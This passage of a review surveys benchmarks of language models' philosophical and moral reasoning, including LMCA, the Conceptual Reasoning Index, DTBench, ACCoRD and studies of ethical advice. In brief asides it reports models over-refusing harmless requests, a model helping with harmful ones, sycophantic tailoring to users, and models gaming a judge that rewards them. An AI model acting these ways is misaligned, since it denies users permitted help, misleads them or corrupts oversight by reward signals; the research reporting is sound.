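| B and C | 0.4 | Correct | 0 |

One of the three pairs is reversed, so the error is 0.4 ÷ 3, or 0.13. Guessing the order of each pair would add half of its gap on average, giving an error of 0.27. Because reversals are weighted by the gap, reversing two critiques that the expert marked 0.45 and 0.43 adds little to a model's error, and a difference that small may be noise.

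In September 2025 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5, with an error of 0.080. Random marks had an error of 0.173, which corresponds to getting half of the total weight wrong, so GPT-5 got about 23 per cent of it wrong. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had an error of 0.158, hardly better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did better, although developers might have trained the newer ones harder to please users, which could have made them worse critics.

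Extra "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train thinking mainly on maths and code, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't transfer to conceptual questions. If they are right, that counts against Shulman's plan to apply ways of reasoning learned on checkable questions to contested ones, although nobody had trained these models on explicit rules as he proposed.

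The ranking error doesn't measure how close the model's marks are to the expert's. A model that gave A, B and C marks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would get a perfect score, even though the expert thought one of them nearly worthless. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which compares the marks themselves. The difference in overall marks counts for half, the difference in strength times centrality for a fifth, correctness and clarity for a tenth each, and dead weight and single issue for a twentieth each. If the expert found the critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall mark count. The measure multiplies strength by centrality because raters often can't say whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one.

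On the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, by 0.9 on the overall mark, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. Its loss was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Caspar Oesterheld, another expert, differed from her only on correctness, by 0.2, for a loss of 0.02.

### GPT-5 against a second expert

Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 of the critiques. By the second measure, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208, about 50 per cent higher. Results were similar for the two other experts who rated more than a hundred critiques. Chi Nguyen's loss was 0.151, compared with GPT-5's 0.211 on the same critiques, and Alexander Kastner's was 0.159, compared with 0.204.

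Some of GPT-5's extra loss could come from using the scale differently from the experts. A model that ranks critiques well but marks generously adds to its loss on every weak critique, and the experts' average overall mark was only a little over 0.3. When Cooper and colleagues scored the overall marks by squared error, only a few leading models beat a program that gave every critique the average mark. Adjusting a model's marks to the experts' scale could remove this part of the gap, but it would not help with the Aunt Dahlia critique, where the model was wrong about the argument.

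The experts' own marks are noisy too, and Cooper and colleagues measured how noisy in a separate exercise. Four experts rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's marks, while a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They had agreed to change a mark only because of a specific consideration, not just because others disagreed.

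| Marks | Average distance from the experts' final average |
|---|---|
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5, because each expert is compared with an average that includes their own final marks, while the model's marks had no influence on it. With four to six experts in the average, this effect is too large to ignore, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

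Discussion may also matter less than it seems to. Cooper reread most of her ratings before the meetings, and this alone reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' marks while rereading, but found them much less helpful than the rereading itself. A tester with a small budget might get much of the benefit of discussion by asking each expert to mark everything twice.

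The experts resolved the great majority of their large disagreements, meaning that no two of them remained more than 0.3 apart. Often they had read the text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Many of the differences over correctness arose because someone had estimated the proportion of true claims by eye and got it wrong. The experts also came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it, and the method depends on this kind of agreement.

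Three large disagreements remained. In one, the experts still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about a critique of the view that poverty does not make people less free because only active interference by others can. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The experts' overall marks for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

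In the third, the position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Marks ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The experts disagreed about how far the position already allowed for this objection, since anyone who proposes relocating people presumably knows that some of them won't want to move.

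In cases like these, an expert's view of the conclusion can influence the mark. People who already think that only interference limits freedom will probably be less moved by the example of the legs. Cooper and colleagues say that rating arguments reduces subjectivity substantially but doesn't eliminate it, and their exercise supports that. They found that differences of interpretation caused far more trouble than differences over conclusions, though they add that other raters might have had a different experience.

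### One main rater

The biggest doubt about LMCA is whose judgement it measures. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, while Oesterheld, who rated the next most, rated 211. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper. The team devised the marking scheme, selected the critiques, wrote some of them and marked them. The long critiques they wrote themselves nearly always got high marks. The raters couldn't see where a critique came from (except in some of the earliest ratings), but they admit it was often obvious.

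A high score therefore shows that a model marks like Cooper. Her marks aren't just personal taste, because three colleagues came fairly close to them without seeing them first. But colleagues tend to have read the same things and to admire the same kind of argument. If the whole team undervalues, say, historical or Aristotelian arguments, the raters will still agree with one another, and a model that values those arguments properly will lose marks for it.

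One of the marking scheme's conventions is that when a position is ambiguous, raters must focus on the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. This is reasonable, but a journal referee might just as reasonably give the critic the benefit of the doubt. The short prompt used for the ranking-error results didn't mention the rule, so a model could have judged an argument well by another sensible standard and still put two critiques in the wrong order.

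This matters more for some critiques than for others. A reader can verify the mistake in the first Aunt Dahlia critique by thinking it through, and it would still be a mistake if six Aristotelians had done the marking. A different panel might well have given a different average for the example of the legs. A user who wants a model to catch bad reasoning can put more trust in LMCA scores than one who wants it to judge how persuasive a thought experiment is.

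Someone could test the objection by recruiting philosophers from outside the team, half one-boxers and half two-boxers, and having them mark critiques of both views under the same scheme. If a one-boxer and a two-boxer agreed about as closely as two one-boxers did, that would be good evidence that experts can judge arguments independently of their conclusions. If they agreed much less closely, a single set of "expert" marks would be misleading, and the tester would need a separate set for each side.

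### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined LMCA with two newer tests. LMCA had by then grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The ratings still depended on one person, Cooper, who had rated all but 16 of the critiques. Given these totals, at least 782 critiques, more than half, must have had only one rating.

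The index runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of it, and the other two tests 20 per cent each. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 ± 2.1. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on this index despite doing better on many other tests, so general ability does not perfectly predict how well a model handles conceptual questions.

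Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable overall score is about 91. They expect a perfect model to get only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' marks are noisy. It should get 100, or very close to it, on the other two tests. LMCA counts for 60% of the overall score and the other tests for 20% each, which gives 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the index calculates the LMCA score from the correlation between the model's overall marks and the average of the experts' overall marks, multiplied by 100, instead of using the ranking error. A model could therefore get a high score while marking far too leniently.

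Under the assumptions used earlier to derive the ceiling of 85, a human expert would score about 70. A correlation of 0.85 means that the experts' marks have a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. Since most critiques have a single rating, another team member's marks would correlate with the panel's at about the same level. A model that scored 75 on LMCA would therefore agree with the panel slightly better than another team member would, even though it would be ten points below the ceiling.

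Four of the six people behind the index work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two work at Anthropic, which made the top-scoring model. LMCA isn't public, so models are less likely to have memorised the marks, but outsiders have to ask Redwood for access to check the marks.

### Right answers in decision theory

DTBench, one of the newer tests, consists of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, including some in which the player is dealing with a copy of itself. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers. Oesterheld wrote nearly all of these, and Cooper checked them all. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. These have no agreed answer, so they don't count towards the score.

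Models answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. Fable 5 got 98 per cent right, where guessing would get 40 per cent. A student with that score would clearly understand the subject, but could still favour taking either one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

A perfect score on DTBench, whose questions have right answers, adds 20 points to a model's index. A model with that score and an index of 73.6 would have a weighted average of only 67 on the other two tests. The LMCA score is therefore a better guide than the index for choosing a model to mark philosophy essays.

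### Consistency and judgement

The third test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's answers to conceptual questions are consistent with each other. The tester might ask the model how likely it is that claim A is true and then, in a separate conversation, how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first. In other items, the model ranks options and the test checks whether its preferences conflict. Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these consistency constraints, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked by hand.

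Inconsistent answers show that a model has made an error, even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. If a model gives A a probability of 0.4 and gives A and B both being true a probability of 0.6, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. Consistency is therefore one of the few things a tester can check on a contested question without a reference panel.

But a model could be perfectly consistent and have terrible judgement. One model might be 99 per cent sure that God exists and another 99 per cent sure that God doesn't, and each could adjust its other probabilities to fit. Both would score 100 on questions about God, though at least one would be badly wrong. The rules of probability restrict how beliefs can be combined, but they don't determine which beliefs to start with or how much a new argument should change them.

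A model can even pass some of the checks by answering 0.5 to every question. Its probability for "A and B" is then never higher than its probability for A, and its probabilities for A and not-A always add up to one. A stricter check would catch this, since the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the probability of A, and 0.5 + 0.5 doesn't equal 0.5. But a model can pass every check of this kind by starting from arbitrary probabilities and calculating the rest correctly.

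Good judges might also fail the test. Philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases depend on the order in which they read the cases, so experts answering in separate sessions would probably contradict themselves sometimes. Some of them might still be very good at spotting flaws in arguments. A low score is a reason to distrust a model's probabilities on that subject, but a high score is little evidence that the model marks arguments well.

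### Worthless critiques by other models

Model judges increasingly mark text that other models wrote, and a mistake like the one about Aunt Dahlia is more serious if such text is especially likely to cause it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines this question as part of an attempt to improve a judge by training it on LMCA. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, a model small enough for the researchers to retrain. They asked it to mark each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without written reasoning, and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Marking this way raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108.

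On one set of critiques kept out of the training, they picked out those that the expert had marked at 0.1 or below.

| Worthless critiques written by | Number | Average mark before training | Marked 0.9 or above before training | Marked 0.9 or above after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge gave top marks to about 17 of the worthless model-written critiques and four of the worthless human-written ones. These are small numbers from a single split of the data, but the difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The judge was too lenient with both kinds of critique, though more so with the model-written ones. On average, it gave even the worthless human-written critiques more than half marks.

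Models may favour their own style, which tends to be fluent and confident, but the way critiques were selected for LMCA could produce the same pattern. The dataset's creators had models write many critiques and had their best model judges rate them all. They kept some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, whether or not the critiques deserved it, and then made a final selection by hand. The human-written critiques did not go through this filter, so the model-written ones include an unusual number of bad critiques that models rate highly.

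The researchers think the filter had a fairly weak effect, because nobody had chosen the critiques to fool this version of Qwen. But models often make similar mistakes, so a critique that fooled one judge may well fool another. The 29 per cent is best read as a result for difficult cases. To find out how often a judge overrates ordinary model-written critiques, a tester would need to have experts mark random samples of model-written and human-written critiques, then compare the judge's mistakes on the two.

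The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and each time the trained judge ranked the test critiques better than the untrained one. Training closed about half of the gap between the judge and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that wrote out its reasoning before marking. On one of the splits they trained the judge for longer, and its error fell further, from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the data and 0.053 after twelve.

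Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques in LMCA, so the judge could have improved just by learning to mark down anything that sounds like a model. To test this, the researchers had it mark rewritten versions of the critiques, and the improvement persisted. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed at first, with training making the judge worse in two of the five cases. With longer training, the Mandarin error in the case they followed up fell from 0.098 to 0.055, almost as low as in English.

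These tests show that the judge had not merely memorised the wording of bad critiques, but it could still be relying on cues that survive rewriting and translation. For instance, model-written critiques might more often make general complaints that would apply to almost any position, and a judge could learn to penalise these without following the argument. This shortcut would often give the right mark, but it would fail on the Aunt Dahlia critique, which is wrong even though it is short, clear and specific.

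A stronger test would change the argument but keep the style the same. For example, one could replace "second premise" with "first premise" throughout the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, changing the rest as little as possible. If the judge follows the reasoning rather than relying on style, its mark should fall sharply.

The trained judge also learned almost entirely from Cooper's marks, and the researchers tested it against marks from the same source, so part of its improvement may come from learning her preferences. That is not a drawback for a team that wants more marks like hers, and a few hundred expert ratings were enough to produce a large gain. A philosophy department with different standards would need to collect some ratings of its own to see whether the gain carried over.

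The researchers hope to use such judges to train models to argue better, as the proposed ladder of graders would. Training would expose a judge's weaknesses more than any of these tests did, because a model rewarded for high marks will tend to produce whatever the judge overrates, which may include a certain kind of empty objection that sounds specific. The researchers expect this to be a major problem. To detect it, experts would have to keep marking samples of the new model's critiques, because the judge's marks would rise whether or not the critiques improved.

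## Testing whether a model can do a philosopher's work

LMCA tests models on marking other people's arguments, which is only part of a philosopher's job. Philosophers also write their own answers, advise people, analyse hard cases and try to define concepts. Researchers have tested models on all of these.

### Passing for Daniel Dennett

One test is whether experts can tell a model's philosophy from a real philosopher's. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, trained GPT-3 further on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded answers that were too short and two that were unsuitable for other reasons, but did not select any for quality.

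Participants saw Dennett's answer mixed in with four from the model and had to pick the real one, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Group | Participants | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80 per cent of the time. The experts scored 51 per cent, which is better than it sounds because they had to pick Dennett's answer from among four fakes. They chose each fake about 12 per cent of the time on average, so they chose Dennett's answer roughly four times as often. If that ratio held with a single fake, they would pick the real answer about 80 per cent of the time.

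Some of the experts' successes had little to do with philosophy. They did best on the questions about David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used surnames. They did worst on whether we could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose one of the model's answers, which credited some existing robots with beliefs and sounded more like Dennett's early work. Dennett later wished he had added a sentence to explain himself.

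So the experts were looking for the answer most like the Dennett they had read. That is reasonable if the job is to guess what a particular philosopher would say, but the model fell well short even at this. On a scale from 1 (not at all like what Dennett might say) to 5 (exactly like it), the experts rated Dennett's own answers 3.73 on average and the model's 2.34.

Resemblance is a poor measure of philosophical quality. On free will, the experts' favourite answer was by GPT-3. It called the question huge and complex and mentioned one kind of freedom, not being physically constrained. Dennett could have said this, but it contains no argument. The researchers also cut the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's, which were at most 122 words, so the model never had to develop a thought beyond a paragraph. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models write far better. But even if one of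 them fooled every expert in this test, we would know only that it can sound like Dennett for a paragraph.

### Advice that the public prefers

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate his advice and GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced.

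Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of those columns. Their own experiment used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that Appiah answered after the model's release. They gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing to imitate, so that raters would not just be choosing between styles. When raters had to choose without knowing who wrote which advice, people recruited online preferred GPT-4's 59.6 per cent of the time and business students preferred it 51.3 per cent of the time.

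A panel of 11 ethics scholars and clergy compared GPT-4's advice with that of Appiah, a leading ethicist, and preferred GPT-4's 55.5 per cent of the time. With so few panel members, the results are compatible with a true preference anywhere from 34 to 75 per cent, so experts could consider GPT-4's advice clearly worse than Appiah's or clearly better.

Lay ratings like these measure *perceived* expertise, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's title. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an early report on the same experiment, includes a GPT-4 reply that shows what a rater can miss. GPT-4 was asked whether a man should tell his spouse, a doctor who works long hours, that he receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund. He said when they met that he was a consultant, and he has since repeatedly assured the doctor that they don't need to work, because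 his income is secure.

GPT-4 advised him warmly and fluently to be open. But it discussed only what he had withheld and never mentioned that he had invented a job, which is arguably worse than keeping a secret. It also said that the doctor might have worked less if they had known there was a safety net, but the man had more or less told them there was one. A rater who liked the tone could easily overlook both problems, and finding such problems is much of an ethicist's job.

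Terwiesch and Meincke asked raters how useful the advice would be to the person with the dilemma, reasoning that most dilemmas have no single best solution. This is a sensible way to evaluate a service, but many dilemmas are about what someone owes to other people, and the doctor in this dilemma might not value the same advice as the husband.

Style probably accounts for some of the public's preference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral explanations by GPT-4 and by people. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that the adults rated GPT-4's explanations higher in almost every respect, but could tell better than chance which ones came from a computer, possibly because those explanations seemed better. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives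 Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, notes that undergraduates wrote the human explanations, and attributes the preference to style. Style is a weaker explanation for Meincke and colleagues' result, because they matched it as closely as they could.

People's stated preferences also differ from their choices. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI, and 72.6 per cent of the answers favoured the human. Another group read both pieces of advice with their sources labelled, and chose the human's 53.2 per cent of the time. A third group read them without labels and chose the human's 46.3 per cent of the time. These figures can help predict whether people will accept a model's advice, but they don't show whether accepting it is justified.

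### Handling a case

A more demanding test breaks moral analysis into steps and compares people and models on each. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six models and a group of non-experts short moral cases and asked them to do five things:

1. Identify the morally relevant features. In the trust-fund case, these might include the invented job and the doctor's long hours.
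2. Give each feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100.
3. Say why each feature matters.
4. Combine these reasons into an overall judgement.
5. Say what further information would help, such as whether the doctor would have preferred to work less.

Lay raters then saw two sets of answers to the same case and chose the better set on each dimension. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each contestant, using the standard Bradley–Terry model. If the non-experts' score is set at 0, a contestant with a score of *β* should beat them with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*β*). GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying features, so raters should prefer its answers to the non-experts' 58 per cent of the time.

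The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of the five dimensions, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. But published cases usually mention little besides the morally important facts, so their writers have already done much of the first step. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

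| Identifying relevant features | Expected wins against non-experts, published cases | Expected wins against non-experts, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No clear difference |

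Claude and Gemini also did worse than the non-experts at weighing features in the new cases. There were no clear differences among the people and models in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models therefore had trouble mainly with noticing what mattered and how much.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that cases without irrelevant details make models look more competent than they are. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The models could have seen the published cases in training, and the second experiment had different human answers and different raters. A better comparison would use the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details.

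The philosophers' result is harder to interpret, because they did no better than the non-experts on any dimension. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps lay raters can't recognise the help it gives. The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers to each case, which probably narrowed the gap between the two groups. On average, 73 per cent of raters chose the more popular answer in a comparison, not far above the 64 per cent expected if the roughly nine raters had tossed coins. If raters can't distinguish philosophers' answers from other people's, a tie with the philosophers doesn't show that a model is as good as an expert.

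The models in this study are now old. In 2026, Seth Lazar, who co-wrote it, described a larger follow-up in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He reports that models now identify morally relevant features better than people, including philosophers, and that irrelevant material no longer distracts them. His team generated 1,000 cases and gave them to models with and without distractions, such as a surrounding chat transcript. The models picked out largely the same features either way, but the distractions completely disrupted a very small model's performance.

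This is good evidence that current models can ignore clutter. It is weaker evidence that they notice everything important, because the experiment only compares each model's answers across versions of the same case. A model that overlooked the invented job in both versions of the trust-fund case would still look reliable. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, and would like to test models on records of real AI agents at work, where nobody has selected the material in advance.

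### Reasons instead of verdicts

Kilov and colleagues could have simply checked whether each model reached the same verdict as the philosophers, and most researchers do something similar. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and three-quarters compared those verdicts with a reference standard, but only 39 per cent assessed the quality of the models' reasoning.

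A major objection to scoring a model's verdicts is that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. MedEthEx, an early system for medical ethics, avoided the problem by learning from a single ethicist, so at best it could predict what that ethicist would say. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the system needed one definite answer for each training case and couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

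A majority vote creates a different problem, because the result may be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Three ethicists might agree, for example, that the man with the trust fund should tell his spouse only if the spouse has a right to know and telling them now would do more good than harm.

| | Right to know? | More good than harm? | Should he tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
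| Ethicist B | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ethicist reasons correctly, but a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

Verdicts can also be right for bad reasons. Kilov and colleagues compare moral questions with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as assuming that division always makes numbers smaller, so its predictions would not show that it was competent at mathematics.

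Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is *reasonable*. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can support them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This standard suits contested questions better than a single correct answer does, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. Lazar would accept that a libertarian who builds morality around selfish non-interference is reasonable, although he thinks this is arguably a bad view. A model could therefore pass this test and still give advice that most ethicists would reject.

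Also, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and none of the 69 papers checked whether they were. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a similar worry from Haas and colleagues, the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Reasons that did not produce the verdict can still be useful to someone who wants considerations to think over. But they do not show how the model will decide future cases, which matters a great deal to anyone who plans to let it decide them.

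### Models that write the marking scheme

Philosophers have also written marking criteria for a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, with 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma in the public half. A criterion for the trust-fund case might be that the answer mentions the invented job. A model writes an analysis, and a model judge checks which criteria the analysis meets. Leading models typically score between 60 and 75 per cent.

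Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that nobody knows whether this is a bad score, because no philosophers have written analyses for comparison. They instead gave the models the philosophers' task of writing criteria. The judge then checked how many of the philosophers' criteria appeared in each model's list.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's criteria | Score for the model's own analysis |
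|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify most of what philosophers consider relevant, but don't include all of it when answering an open-ended question. The small models' results suggest some caution, since Mistral 7B covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model. Mistral may be able to identify what philosophers look for. But a list of general questions, such as whether the answer considers everyone affected, could also cover many specific points if the judge is generous, and the scoring didn't penalize unhelpful criteria. The analyses separate strong models from weak ones much better than the lists do.

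A second result raises the same question. GPT-5.4 and another model rewrote 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria because they were too specific, and the average score for the analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Zhu and Lazar see this as correcting a flaw, since the philosophers' instructions were to keep the criteria general. But less specific criteria are easier for any model to meet. After the change, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

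Experts may be most needed for the specific points. Zhu and Lazar took 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have most to add, and looked at what the philosophers' and the models' criteria each left out. The models contributed more than twice as many extra points as the philosophers. Many of the models' points were about method, such as separating facts from assumptions or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers more often added particular consequences for careers, relationships and institutions. Models did most of the classifying here too, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

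Lazar thinks that reasoning about a single written case is now "either solved or solvable", and that models are weaker at keeping their judgements consistent with one another. His team wrote 100 series of seven statements. Within each series, every statement describes more of something good or bad than the one before. The team then had models repeatedly choose between these and other statements. A model that prefers saving ten lives to some alternative should prefer saving a hundred at least as strongly. The best models kept to the expected order 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

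Models can also be poor judges of when a rule deserves to be followed. Lazar's team asked them to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused these requests almost as often as requests they had good reason to refuse. Grok helped with nearly everything, including obviously harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Lazar blames the developers' training rather than a lack of ability.

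### The Counterexample Game

Much philosophy consists of proposing a definition, finding a case it gets wrong and revising the definition. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Drucker and Mahowald had models both propose definitions and find counterexamples to them.

One of their games started from the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The attacking model, Claude Opus 4.5, described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Poker is still a game, so the definition fails, and all five human experts accepted the counterexample. After the definition was repaired, the attacker proposed children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game the new definition wrongly excluded. Four of the experts rejected this because they didn't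 think make-believe without rules is a game. Opus, acting as judge, accepted it, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

The experts accepted 32 per cent of the 60 counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60 per cent. Opus and an expert gave different verdicts in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of these Opus accepted a counterexample that the expert rejected. Opus still agreed with individual experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. The average kappa was 0.33 between Opus and an expert, and 0.27 between two experts.

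Opus also rated the importance of each counterexample, and its ratings correlated at 0.59 with the experts' combined ratings. A user could try keeping only the counterexamples that Opus rates as important, then have experts check whether this lowers the accepted share to a sensible level without discarding the good ones.

Playing for longer didn't produce better definitions. In games of 50 rounds between models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings for accuracy rose a little over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples it judged valid dropped from 48 to 9 per cent, and the experts would probably have accepted even fewer.

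The drop in valid counterexamples doesn't seem to mean that the definitions were improving, because their accuracy ratings did not keep rising. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models were often repairing faults that didn't exist and tended to respond to each new case by adding an exception. Showing the models the whole history of the game made no difference. When Opus played against itself, it repeatedly added and removed some requirements, such as the condition that an expert must understand principles as well as know facts.

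Some concepts may also have no neat definition. Wittgenstein's example was the word "game", whose uses share only a family resemblance, with no feature common to all. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play under the same conditions, so we don't know whether philosophers would have done better in 50 quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions over decades, but they had much more time for each step.

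The experiment's rules also put the models at a disadvantage. The repairing model had to revise the definition after every counterexample, however bad. A philosopher faced with the make-believe case could have replied that make-believe isn't a game and left the definition alone. The experiment would be worth repeating with that option, because philosophers have to recognise bad objections as well as answer good ones.

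## Ruling out agreement reached for the wrong reasons

A model could do well on any of these tests without judging arguments as experts do. Its training data might include the experts' answers, for example, or it might tailor its answers to what the person asking wants to hear. Such shortcuts may fail on new questions, where people most want a stand-in.

Most of the checks work by changing something a good judge would ignore and seeing whether the model's answers change. Some answers change by chance, so the tester should also repeat the original prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) take the share of verdicts that change under the test, subtract the share that change on repetition, and call the difference the *excess*. If 20 per cent of verdicts change when the user states an opinion and 5 per cent change on repetition, the excess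 is 15 percentage points.

### Memorised answers

The best protection against memorisation is to test the model against answers that nobody has published, such as the results of a new survey or expert marks kept off the internet.

If only published items are available, the tester can check for memorisation by giving the model a title or an opening and asking for details of the rest. Correct details that nobody could guess are good evidence that the model has seen the text. Other successes may be luck, such as naming an author with a common surname. A model whose training data ended before publication can only guess, so it provides a baseline. Asking a model whether it recognises a text is less reliable, since it may answer yes for a text it can't have seen.

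These probes can also miss memorisation. A model that can't recite an essay's marks may still have read a discussion of the essay and learned which objections people accepted. A better check is to alter the question so that the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only half the time. The expected value is then $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, even by the one-boxers' method of calculation. A model that still recommends one box is probably repeating what it has read about the standard version.

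Philosophers know the literature, so it's fair for a model to know it too. But the tester makes a mistake by taking the model's recall of a famous objection as evidence that it could assess an unfamiliar one.

### The format of the question

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested both recall and reasoning in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* and found that scores depended heavily on how they asked the questions. They took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave twelve models a passage with either an argument's premises or its conclusion, and asked them to recover the missing part.

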